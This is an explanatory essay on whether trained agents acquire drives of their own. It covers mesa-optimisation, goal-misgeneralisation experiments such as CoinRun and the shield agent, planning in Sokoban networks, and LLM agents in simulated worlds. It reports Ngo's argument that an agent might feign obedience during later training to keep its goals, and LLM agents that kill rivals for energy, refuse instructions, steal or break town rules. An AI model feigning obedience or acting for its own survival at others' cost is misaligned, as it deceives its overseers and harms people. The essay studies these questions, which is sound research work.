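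Training is a search through possible networks. If it finds a network that also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. Nobody writes this objective down, and because training selects for good actions, the network can end up with any objective that leads to them in the training games.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" says that evolution produced both plants, which carry out fixed responses, and human brains, which plan. The paper offers this as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that selection can produce a system that plans. Its more careful argument is about when a network benefits from searching.

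Suppose that training has a budget of $P$ bits of optimisation, where one bit is enough to halve the number of candidates. The environment contains $N$ situations, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can spend the budget on ready-made responses, which it has to divide among all $N$ situations. It can also spend $f(x)$ bits on building a network that does $x$ bits of searching in whatever situation it meets. The best amount of searching is

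$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose the network has a budget of 1,000 bits, and $x$ bits of searching use up $f(x)=x^2$ of them, a formula invented for this example. With two situations, the best mix is 1 bit of searching and 499.5 bits of ready-made tuning for each situation. With 20, it is 10 bits of searching and 45 of tuning for each. With 100, the whole budget should go into searching, which yields about 32 bits per situation, compared with 10 from ready-made responses alone.

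Variety therefore favours networks that search, and so does memory, because it gives a network more time to finish a computation. But training improves networks in small steps, so search can develop only if a partial version is already somewhat useful. Hubinger and colleagues also thought ready-made responses were generally better for many systems of 2019, since developers used far more computing power to train a network than to run it.

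The hiders had memory and varied arenas, but those arenas did not each need a completely different policy, because blocking whichever gap is open works in most of them. XLand, with its much greater variety of games, comes closer to the model. But neither Baker and colleagues nor Stooke and colleagues report finding an internal search in their networks. A network might also have a drive without internal search. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

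Hubinger and colleagues also explain why an objective might differ from the reward. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. They describe such proxies as a form of pre-computation, which works as long as the proxy reliably leads to the real objective. It can fail when circumstances change. A cleaning robot that has come to value sweeping up dust might scatter the dust and sweep it up again if it gets the chance.

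A locked ramp could be a proxy of this kind. A hider that valued locked ramps for their own sake would not have to work out in every game how they help it stay hidden.

Staying hidden is much easier to track than fitness, though. Early humans could not observe DNA, so none of them could have wanted to spread it, and selection can't favour a desire that nobody has. A hider can often see whether a seeker has a clear view of it, so a substitute goal was less necessary in training than in evolution.

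### Competition and resources

In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a reason to expect more from training with rivals. He imagines agents that compete to gather virtual food. To get more, they might develop theories of their simulated physics, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. Only food is rewarded, so much of the pressure to learn these things comes from the other agents.

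Ngo expects such agents to acquire "core motivations" for whatever was useful in almost every situation they met, such as gathering resources and building coalitions. Competition might favour goals like these over reflexes, because a reflex fails once rivals find a way around it, while resources stay useful when strategies change. Bostrom starts with an agent that already has goals and asks what else it would pursue. Ngo describes how training gives an agent goals in the first place, so his argument could explain how something useful becomes a drive.

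Such a motivation might survive later training. In Ngo's example, an agent that has learned to amass resources gets a little more training to run a company without hoarding anything for itself. It could lose the motivation, or it could infer that feigning obedience now will get it more resources later. Ngo thinks feigned obedience is more likely, because it takes only one new inference, while losing the motivation means removing a goal that long training has reinforced.

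Ngo therefore proposes giving agents human instructions during the long phase of training, with many of the instructions conflicting with the agents' existing goals. A commenter objected that agents might then obey only to survive and gain resources. Ngo shared the concern but hoped that timing would help. He compared it to the difference between starting a new task 20% and 99% of the way through training. If he is right, the order of an agent's experiences matters as well as their number.

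Hide-and-seek supports this argument only weakly. Hiders began to lock their spare boxes after seekers had learned to surf on them, so controlling boxes was useful only in some situations. Energy in Ackley and Littman's ecosystem fits the argument better, but the creatures there also inherited a network that could evaluate energy.

### Many values instead of one

A trained agent might also have several aims that each depend on context. Turner and another alignment researcher, Quintin Pope, proposed a theory like this for people, called shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrates it with friendship. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre becomes active and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. The result is a "shard", an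 influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. On this theory, people's values consist of many shards.

If training works similarly, a hider might have one tendency that activates when it sees a ramp and another that activates when it sees a seeker, but no overall aim of staying hidden. With the lock disabled, such a hider might find another way to block a ramp in a familiar arena but not in a strange one, where nothing activates the relevant tendency. A negative result in one unusual arena would therefore rule out only a drive that operates everywhere.

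Shard theory is based on how people learn during their lives rather than on how species evolve, so it could hold even if evolution is a poor model of training.

### Evolution shaped the reward, not the policy

Sweets still activate the reward circuits that natural selection built into the brain. A craving for sweets therefore shows that the brain's reward differs from fitness, but not that a person has learned to pursue something other than reward, which a drive in the sense used here would require. In hide-and-seek, OpenAI wrote the reward, and training changed only the policy.

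In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, matches evolution with engineers, the human genome with the code they write, learning within a lifetime with training, and an adult's thoughts and actions with the trained agent.

Byrnes was mainly predicting how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He expects them to design the learning algorithm themselves, as they have with the well-known algorithms so far. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, rather than running generations of random designs and keeping the ones that flew better. He agrees that ordinary reinforcement learning has two layers, a learning algorithm and the policy it edits, but he objects to treating this as evidence that an automated search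 will produce a general intelligence as evolution did.

Pope made a related case in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden leap in AI abilities, but part of his argument concerns values. Assuming a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Selection then slightly changes the mix of genes, and everything the brain learned is lost unless culture passes it on. Gradient descent instead changes the network itself at every step, and each step builds on the last.

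Pope also disputes the common view that evolution trained people in one environment and they now act in another. People today learn from scratch in a world with sweet shops, and no ancient forager grew up on the savanna and then moved there. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two separate training runs. A hider moved to an arena without seekers would be different, because the same policy would learn in one setting and then act in another.

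Hubinger and colleagues already noted part of this difference in 2019. Evolution can specify a brain only through DNA, which they call an information funnel. The funnel favours compact designs, such as a brain that plans and values a few simple things it can perceive. Deep learning has no such funnel because it sets each weight directly.

### Replies and selective breeding

Pope concluded that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI development. He compared evolution to a fictional company whose cars sometimes explode because they have landmines for hubcaps, and argued that other car makers have nothing to learn from those explosions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that explaining one development in human history doesn't make the rest of evolution irrelevant, and that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments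 from similar cases. He also asked what we should think if the company with the landmines had built the world's best cars, presumably because evolution did produce human intelligence. One reply to Mowshowitz was that when two cases have entirely different causes, the outcome of one is no evidence about the other.

Mowshowitz is right that a comparison can be useful even when the mechanisms differ. Evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that pursue others. But we can't infer from this how often gradient descent will do the same, because human desires diverged from fitness when evolution produced a reward system, and the hiders' training included no such step.

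Even if learning within a lifetime is the better comparison, trained agents could still have drives. Most parents would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed their child. They seem to value the child, not just the activity of their reward circuits. The commenter who defended the comparison with lifetime learning thought that experiments on AI models would be even more relevant.

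Since Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared, part of the debate has turned to breeding. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training is more like breeding than natural selection. This fits hide-and-seek in one respect, since the designers watched what the hiders did and added a penalty when some ran off with boxes. But a breeder also selects by results, so a shepherd who keeps the dogs that herd best may get dogs that love to chase sheep, dogs that want praise, or both.

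*The Selfish Machine* considers the view that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and favours altruism only under specific conditions, so it tends to produce selfish, power-hungry agents. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that selection alone doesn't make AI selfish, because the result depends on the selection pressures. It was replying to the researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who warned that AI capable of evolving could be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. The hiders are a small-scale example of how selection pressures matter. Their whole team lost points whenever a seeker could see one of them, so training favoured helping teammates as well as defeating rivals.

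### Comparing the experiments with evolution

The comparison with evolution fits some experiments much better than others. In the table, "a life" means an animal's lifetime in evolution, an agent's training between two copying events in capture the flag, and a single game in hide-and-seek and XLand.

| | What the outer process selects for | What it can alter | Does the agent learn within its life? | Does it have a reward signal of its own? |
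|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Inclusive fitness | Genes, which shape the body, reward circuits, learning rules and some inborn behaviour | Yes, in many animals | Yes, in animals that learn from reward |
| Capture the flag | Winning matches | The reward table and training settings; it also copies whole networks | Yes, from its own reward table | Yes, during training |
| Hide-and-seek | Staying hidden or finding hiders | The policy's weights, directly | Only by remembering what happens in the game | No, it comes from OpenAI's formula |
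| XLand | Satisfying the goal of each game | The policy's weights, directly, and the rules for choosing training tasks | Only through memory; the later agent AdA also remembers earlier attempts | No, though the first agents' network represented whether the goal was satisfied |

Capture the flag comes closest to natural selection, because one process evolved the reward while another learned from it. The reward was a table of only 13 numbers, which could pass on very little information, but agents also copied whole networks, including what they had learned. Ackley and Littman's creatures are more like animals in this respect, because they did not inherit what their parents had learned.

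How well the analogy with natural selection fits hide-and-seek depends on what counts as a life. If a life is one game, training corresponds to evolution, acting on the policy over hundreds of millions of lives. If a life is the whole training run, training is lifetime learning, as Byrnes suggests, and only the designers fill the role of evolution. The experiment is the same under both descriptions, so choosing between them can't establish whether the hiders have a drive.

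Gradient descent gave AdA a policy that can itself learn, which complicates the objection that training sets a policy directly. AdA resembles an evolved learner more than a hider does, although its reward came from the task.

### Why long training doesn't settle it

Hide-and-seek and XLand involved similar amounts of training. The hiders reached their last strategy after 458 million games of 240 steps, or about 110 billion steps. The final XLand agent trained for at least 120 billion steps, yet it showed no lasting tendency to pursue its first goal when researchers changed the goal mid-game.

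More training can also work against a drive. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network may first become good at pursuing proxies and only later, if at all, come to pursue what the reward measures. For this to happen, training has to include situations where the two goals lead to different behavior. In one of their examples, the reward is for light, and the only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button, which always works after ten seconds. A network that wants to press the button behaves just like one that wants light, however long training continues.

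Similarly, more games against seekers that climb ramps would not correct a hider that valued locked ramps for their own sake. Adding games without seekers would not be enough either, because an unseen hider earns full reward whether or not it locks the ramps. Training would begin to correct the hider only if locking reduced its reward in those games, for example if pellets vanished while it was locking a ramp.

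## Experiments that separate what an agent can do from what it pursues

To find out which of two outcomes an agent pursues, researchers train it where the two always coincide, then test it where they don't. Most of these experiments use a single agent, and the best known uses a platform game.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward.

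In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. They then moved the coin to a random spot that the character could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an outcome other than the rewarded one. An agent that died at the first obstacle would also have missed the coin, but because it lacked skill.

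How often an agent gets the coin can be a misleading measure of whether it pursues the coin, because the coin often lies on its way. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The gap may reflect only some skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to measure how often their agents would miss it by chance. The agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often, so seeing it may have influenced them slightly.

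Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomness reduced it further. Such a small share may not be enough in other games. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze, varying its position within a region around the top-right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

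### Useless keys and shields

Two other experiments come closer to the locked ramps, because the agents pursued something that had only ever been a means. In the first, also by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless and fetching them delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures that showed the keys it was already carrying.

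Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields destroyed monsters but earned no points. In 25-step training games, monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test games, the agent often destroyed them all and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced grids without monsters, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

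The shield agent could see the whole grid, including that no monsters were left. It still collected shields when they were no longer useful, which meets the first of the four tests, and it lost apples by doing so. But a habit of walking to any shield in view would produce the same result. Nobody took away the usual way of picking up shields or keys to see whether the agents would find another.

### Following a bad guide

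Shah and colleagues also describe a two-agent case in which the learner had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, and lost points for visiting a wrong sphere. In some training games, a scripted partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the learner came to follow it, although it was not rewarded for following. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always used a wrong order, the learner still followed and scored far worse than a random policy.

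This learner received its previous reward as an input, so unlike the hiders it could detect that things were going badly. But no partner had ever misled it in training, so it had little reason to learn that a partner might be wrong. Following could have been a habit, a drive to stay with the partner, or a method that the learner failed to abandon. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation doesn't distinguish between these, because it requires only that the behaviour fit some other goal. It explicitly doesn't require the agent to represent that goal or to have a "desire" to pursue it.

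### A pull towards the end, or a habit of moving right?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the CoinRun agent as having learned the goal "go to the end of the level". Langosco and colleagues favour a simpler description, "move right". To test whether the agent was moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level, they let the character pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

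The value function gave its highest values to positions just left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference. The policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they trained on the same rewards. So if OpenAI's value function rated locked ramps highly, that would not show that the hiders' policy pursued them.

The wall test doesn't rule out that the agent is pursuing whatever lies farthest right. If it is instead following a habit, the plausible version combines a default direction with the skills needed to survive on the way, since holding down one button wouldn't get it past moving obstacles.

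The second test, whether the agent finds new means, would distinguish an agent drawn to the end of the level from one with a habit of moving right. An experimenter could block the direct route and leave a detour that starts to the left. The first agent should take the detour, while the second would keep pushing against the barrier. She would have to check that the agent could go left, perhaps by first training it on short detours in levels with no visible end. *CoinRun* reports that its standard agent stayed stuck in a situation where an agent trained by another method went back for the coin. That fits a habit slightly better, although what lay behind the agent was the coin, not the end of the level.

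The third test is whether an agent gives up reward, and running past the coin doesn't pass it. This agent may never have learned that coins matter, in which case it had no reason to treat missing one as a loss. On the present evidence, habit is the simpler explanation for its behavior.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

A habit of moving in a fixed direction explains less of an agent's behavior in a maze, where the route to the top-right corner can include turns in every direction. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the empty top-right corner.

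Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two places separated at some square. From three distances, such as that between the cheese and the corner, they could predict the agent's choice 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. Cheese that was close in a straight line attracted the agent more, even when the researchers accounted for the length of the path. The network seems to have had more than one goal, with what it saw determining which one it pursued, much as shard theory would suggest. (Alexander Turner, who helped to develop that theory, is one of the paper's authors.)

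The network's activity about halfway through forms 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced those 11 grids with the ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. The move changed in only 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 numbers to +5.5, the agent often headed for the matching part of the maze.

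This control was only partial. The agent was hard to steer to places far from its usual route to the corner, and editing all 11 grids worked only slightly better than editing one. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network probably also track the cheese.

The edits show that the network represents where the cheese is and uses this to choose its path. An agent that only had the skill of fetching cheese would need such a representation too. The 11 grids also track the cheese, which training rewarded, whereas the behaviour that looks most like a drive is the trip to the empty corner. That trip is still more interesting than the CoinRun agent's run past the coin, because this network does register the cheese and in some mazes leaves it behind. It gives something up only if the cheese attracts it in those mazes, and its choices alone don't show whether that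 is so.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

An agent that only reacts to what it sees can't have worked out a new way to reach a goal. Research on the puzzle game Sokoban shows that a network can learn to do more than react, even without a built-in planner. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull a box back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a network to play the box-pushing puzzle using a model-free method. They fitted simple formulas, called linear probes, to predict from the network's internal activity which way it would push each box. The predictions were over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. When the researchers altered this activity, the pushes changed accordingly in up to 82.5% of cases, counting success in any direction that didn't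 obviously ruin the level.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) observed plans forming in a similar network. The network extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. In levels with a short and a long way to the boxes, the researchers added activity that marked the short way as one the agent would never take and signalled the first step of the long way. The agent then took the long way and solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size had the same result in about 30% of attempts.

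Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the mechanism. Certain grids in the network store the planned pushes, with one direction per grid, and the network's connections extend each route square by square. An obstacle produces negative activity that spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, so another route can take over. Clearing the contents of these grids lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other grids lowered it by 10.5%.

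Bush and colleagues think the network evaluates its plans. The 2024 study, however, found no sign that it assigns values to rival plans and picks the best, though that team has low confidence in this negative result. If the result is correct, the network plans but isn't an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't search by scoring possibilities against an explicit objective.

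The most telling result for the second test comes from Taufeeque and colleagues, who forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering. In most cases, the network formed a better plan and followed it. So it can reach the same result by another route, which a simple habit would not allow. But putting boxes on targets earned reward throughout training, and these experiments didn't make that result worthless. The network might start planning whenever a box and a target are in view, whether or not the result matters. It would then be pursuing the result out of habit while adapting how it gets there, a combination that the usual contrast between habits and goals leaves out.

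### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score for how well a supposed goal predicts what an agent does. For a single choice among $n$ actions, it is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a|s)-\log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $U$ is the supposed goal, $\pi$ is the agent's real policy, and $\pi_\beta$ is a model of an agent that pursues $U$ with competence $\beta$. The score measures how much better the model does than blind guessing.

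In their example, a mouse stands between two sides of a box, with cheese on one of them. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model predicts exactly that. Its average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2=-0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5=-0.69$ for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure as they define it ignores the sign.)

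The same calculation applies to a simplified CoinRun with one choice, left or right. In training, the coin and the end of the level are both on the right, and an agent that always goes right scores 0.69 for either goal. If the coin is then on the left in half of the episodes, the agent's score for the coin falls to 0, because the coin's position no longer helps predict the agent's move. Its score for the end of the level stays at 0.69. The measure can therefore separate the two goals, but only after someone has moved the coin. It still can't distinguish pursuing the end of the level from a habit of going right, since both predict the same move.

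Instrumental goals cause a similar difficulty. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence a result only through an intermediate outcome, it scores at least as high for that outcome as for the result. If hiders could affect whether they were seen only by locking ramps, they would score at least as high for locking ramps as for hiding. The score may also be impractical to compute for large problems, and the experiments used a grid of 4 by 10 squares.

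Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and point out that one can divide goals this way indefinitely. This is a good reason not to speak of *the* goal of an agent, but a weaker objection to comparing two named candidates, such as the coin and the end of the level.

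Their other objection matters more for agents trained by competition. Suppose two mice are racing for the cheese and one of them runs the other way. The second mouse has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides. The calculations then grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Langosco and colleagues also concede that multi-agent systems don't fit naturally into their formal test. With trained hiders, an experimenter can partly avoid this problem by freezing the seekers' policy, which makes them part of the environment, or by removing the seekers altogether.

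### Three arenas for hide-and-seek

An experimenter could build such tests for hiders with OpenAI's public code. She would start with hiders that have learned to lock ramps and train them further in the blue-floored arenas of the earlier example, which have pellets but no seekers or ramps. Each box would release pellets at intervals until a hider locked it, so the hiders could learn that locking a box loses them pellets. The arenas would also contain steps, a new kind of object that hiders could climb to reach pellets on a ledge. Ordinary games with ramps and seekers would continue alongside this training to preserve the old skills. She would then freeze the network and test the hiders in three new arenas.

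The first has a blue floor and ramps that release nothing, so locking them has no effect except to take time. As with the invisible coin, she needs a base rate, which she could get by giving the same extra training to a policy saved before the hiders learned to lock ramps.

In the second, the ramps release pellets as the boxes did. She can increase the number of pellets in each release so that locking means giving up more of them.

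The third experiment replaces the ramps with steps, which the hiders have climbed but have never seen a seeker use. It needs two versions, one with seekers and an ordinary floor, and one with no seekers and a blue floor. The first version shows whether the hiders recognise that steps are as dangerous as ramps.

| Arena | Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No seekers | Locking falls to the base rate | A skill or an instrumental goal, not a drive |
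| No seekers | Locking continues while the hiders collect pellets | A habit or a drive |
| No seekers | Locking continues and the hiders still hide | Unclear, because they may not have applied the lesson about the floor |
| Locking has a price | Locking continues at a low price and stops at a high one | The hiders weigh locking against pellets, as they would with a drive |
| Locking has a price | Locking continues at the same rate whatever the price | Probably a habit, if the same hiders leave costly boxes unlocked |
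| Steps instead of ramps | The hiders secure the steps only when there are seekers | An instrumental goal of keeping climbable objects out of reach |
| Steps instead of ramps | The hiders secure the steps with and without seekers | A drive, if they also pay a price to do it |
| Steps instead of ramps | The hiders ignore the steps even when there are seekers | The behaviour is tied to ramps, or the hiders don't see the danger |

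She should repeat this with several hiders from separate training runs, since one run might produce a habit and another something more flexible. The shield experiment suggests that hiders in the first arena may lock fewer ramps than usual but more than the base rate. The second arena would then matter most, because a weakened habit and a weak drive should respond differently as hiders have to give up more to lock a ramp.

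## Motives in agents built on language models

The hiders' network started with random weights, so any drive it acquired must have come from playing hide-and-seek. Before a language model plays its first game, its developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, then usually train it further to follow instructions. That writing is full of people who fear death, get bored and want to win, and a model that predicts what they do next has to capture something of their motives.

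When an agent built on a language model avoids danger in a game, it may therefore be doing what a character in a story would do. This doesn't make the behaviour a pretence, since a tendency learned from text could still meet the definition of a drive. But it would be evidence of the effects of training on human writing, not of competition or a struggle for survival.

### Thirteen agents on an island

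Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put thirteen agents called Eko on a simulated island for 30 hours each and gave them no task. Each agent was a coding assistant running on Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic. The island had raised platforms, a high point called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko received a text description of these objects and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Every hour the program restored the island and cleared the conversation but kept the files where Eko had recorded events and techniques.

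The agents built towers, bowled the rock at cubes and used the ring as a basketball hoop. One lost the ring in the ocean and laid out a heart in its memory. Another celebrated a 50-cycle juggling marathon, then noticed that it had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw takes to rise and fall. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Cloos and colleagues count such episodes as play because they involve self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the agent readily changes or drops. They don't claim to have found the mechanism behind this behaviour.

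No instruction mentioned games, but the persona file given to each agent included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." To see how much this mattered, the researchers ran five agents without the file and with a shorter prompt, and found no clear difference in the range of activities. They also ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, all with the persona file. These ten agents did much less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying a pattern on the ground.

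So the persona file was apparently neither necessary nor sufficient, and the choice of model mattered more. The comparison is imperfect because the coding program changed along with the model. The agents without a persona also still had a template for their notes, with instructions to mark hypotheses and record what would confirm or refute them, which is close to asking for experiments.

The agents also needed help to stay active. Whenever one stopped, an automatic message prompted it to carry on doing whatever it wanted. Without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. An agent with a standing drive to explore shouldn't need restarting every hour, although the decline may only mean that models work worse in very long conversations.

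Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed but wanted more evidence about the cognition behind the behaviour. She told MIT Technology Review that the models might be playing, but that the paper doesn't establish it, according to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), an earlier study without an island, let its agents do what they wanted. They carried out projects, investigated themselves or philosophised. An agent's choice of activity depended on its model and varied little between runs. This also suggests that agents already prefer certain activities before they enter an environment.

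### Deleting what the agents had written

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with thirteen fresh copies. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, while the fresh ones averaged 3.5. Eight experienced agents and only two fresh ones built more than two five-block towers. The experienced agents had no advantage at building a single tall tower, and two of them did worse than every fresh agent.

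The model's weights never changed, so the difference had to come from the files. The researchers tested this by deleting every mention of one technique or belief and rerunning the agent five times per task. One agent had discovered that throwing the rock hard produces new cubes. Without its notes on this, it built two towers on average instead of six, and its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. A second agent had learned to throw a block in mid-jump, which the designers didn't know their simulator allowed. Without those notes, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. A third agent wrongly believed it had to throw blocks onto a tower rather than place them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted this belief.

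When the researchers removed a piece of knowledge, the agent lost the matching ability, which is unusually clean evidence about skill. The results are not evidence about motive, because the prompt set the goal in these tests and removing knowledge changed only how well the agent could reach it.

Missing knowledge can look like a motive. One agent drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. It may have drawn so much because it believed there was little else to do, rather than out of a passion for drawing. Its notes recorded, as verified, that jumping barely lifted it and that climbing was a dead end. Both claims were false, and it was the only agent that never got onto a platform.

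The same method could test for motives if an experimenter deleted a pastime from the agent's notes instead of a technique. She could remove every mention of the drawings and restart the agent with no task. If it then drew no more than a fresh copy does, its interest in drawing had existed only in the notes. She could also leave the drawings in and delete the false belief about jumping. If the agent then went climbing, it had never had much of a preference for drawing.

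### A survival rule and one added sentence

The creatures that evolved in the simulated ecosystems described earlier had no language. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight language models into a similar world, based on the classic Sugarscape simulation. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays still, and it dies when its energy runs out.

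The prompt stated that agents would die without energy and could kill others to take their energy, but it contained no instruction to survive. It also listed each agent's parent and descendants and included a request for the agent's "thoughts and feelings". In human writing, a passage that begins like this usually continues with someone trying to stay alive.

In the harshest trials, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and no other energy was available. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence to the prompt telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate dropped to 16.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

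They take GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, since an agent that thinks it is only playing has less to fear. That is possible, but the sentence didn't change the rules, and an agent that ran out of energy still died. The sentence may have prompted GPT-4o to act like someone playing a game rather than a desperate survivor. The sample is also small. The numbers fit six trials per condition, with GPT-4o attacking in five trials without the sentence and one with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in twelve.

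Another experiment comes close to the third test, whether an agent gives something up for the outcome. The agents had to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When it led through poison that the prompt described as deadly, compliance fell to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of these refusals may have served the task, because an agent that expects to die on the way can't collect the treasure.

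Together, the two experiments are evidence against a general survival drive in at least one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half the trials of the first experiment but always walked into the poison in the second. An agent that valued its survival enough to kill for it should have hesitated at the poison, unless it valued obeying the instruction even more.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. Their results fit this explanation, but all eight models they tested were finished commercial models, so the behaviour could also come from the training that developers add after a model has learned from human writing.

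### Emergence World

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe a larger simulation by their company, Emergence AI. Ten agents live in a town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools for moving, talking, trading and voting. They die if they run out of energy or if the others vote to remove them. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson. The company ran five such worlds for 15 days with the same roles, rules and starting conditions, changing only the language model.

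The crime figures for the four single-model worlds below come from Newswav's *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, and the survival figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Model behind the agents | Alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | More than 680 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None (all dead within four days) | 183 |
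| GPT-5-mini | None (all dead within seven days) | 2 |
| A mixture of the four | 3 of 10 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |

A rule that agents die without energy was not enough to create a drive to survive in every world. Gizmodo reports that the GPT-5-mini agents failed to take the actions that would have kept them alive, and Verdict relays the company's claim that one agent in the study chose to end its own existence. The rule was the same in every world, so the differences must come largely from what the models had learned before the simulation began.

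Human writing alone probably doesn't explain these differences either. Large language models learn from broadly similar text, but each company decides how to train its model afterwards. There was a comparable difference between two of Google's models in AI Village, a project that gives agents long, open-ended goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave up, and spent days convinced that it was trapped before it published a plea for help. Gemini 3 Pro kept going through setbacks and expressed no distress.

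Survival also takes skill, and GPT-5-mini is a small model. Its agents may have wanted to live, in whatever sense applies, but lost track of their energy among 120 tools. An experimenter could test this by giving them a single, obvious command that restores energy. If they still ran out of energy, lack of skill would be a poor explanation.

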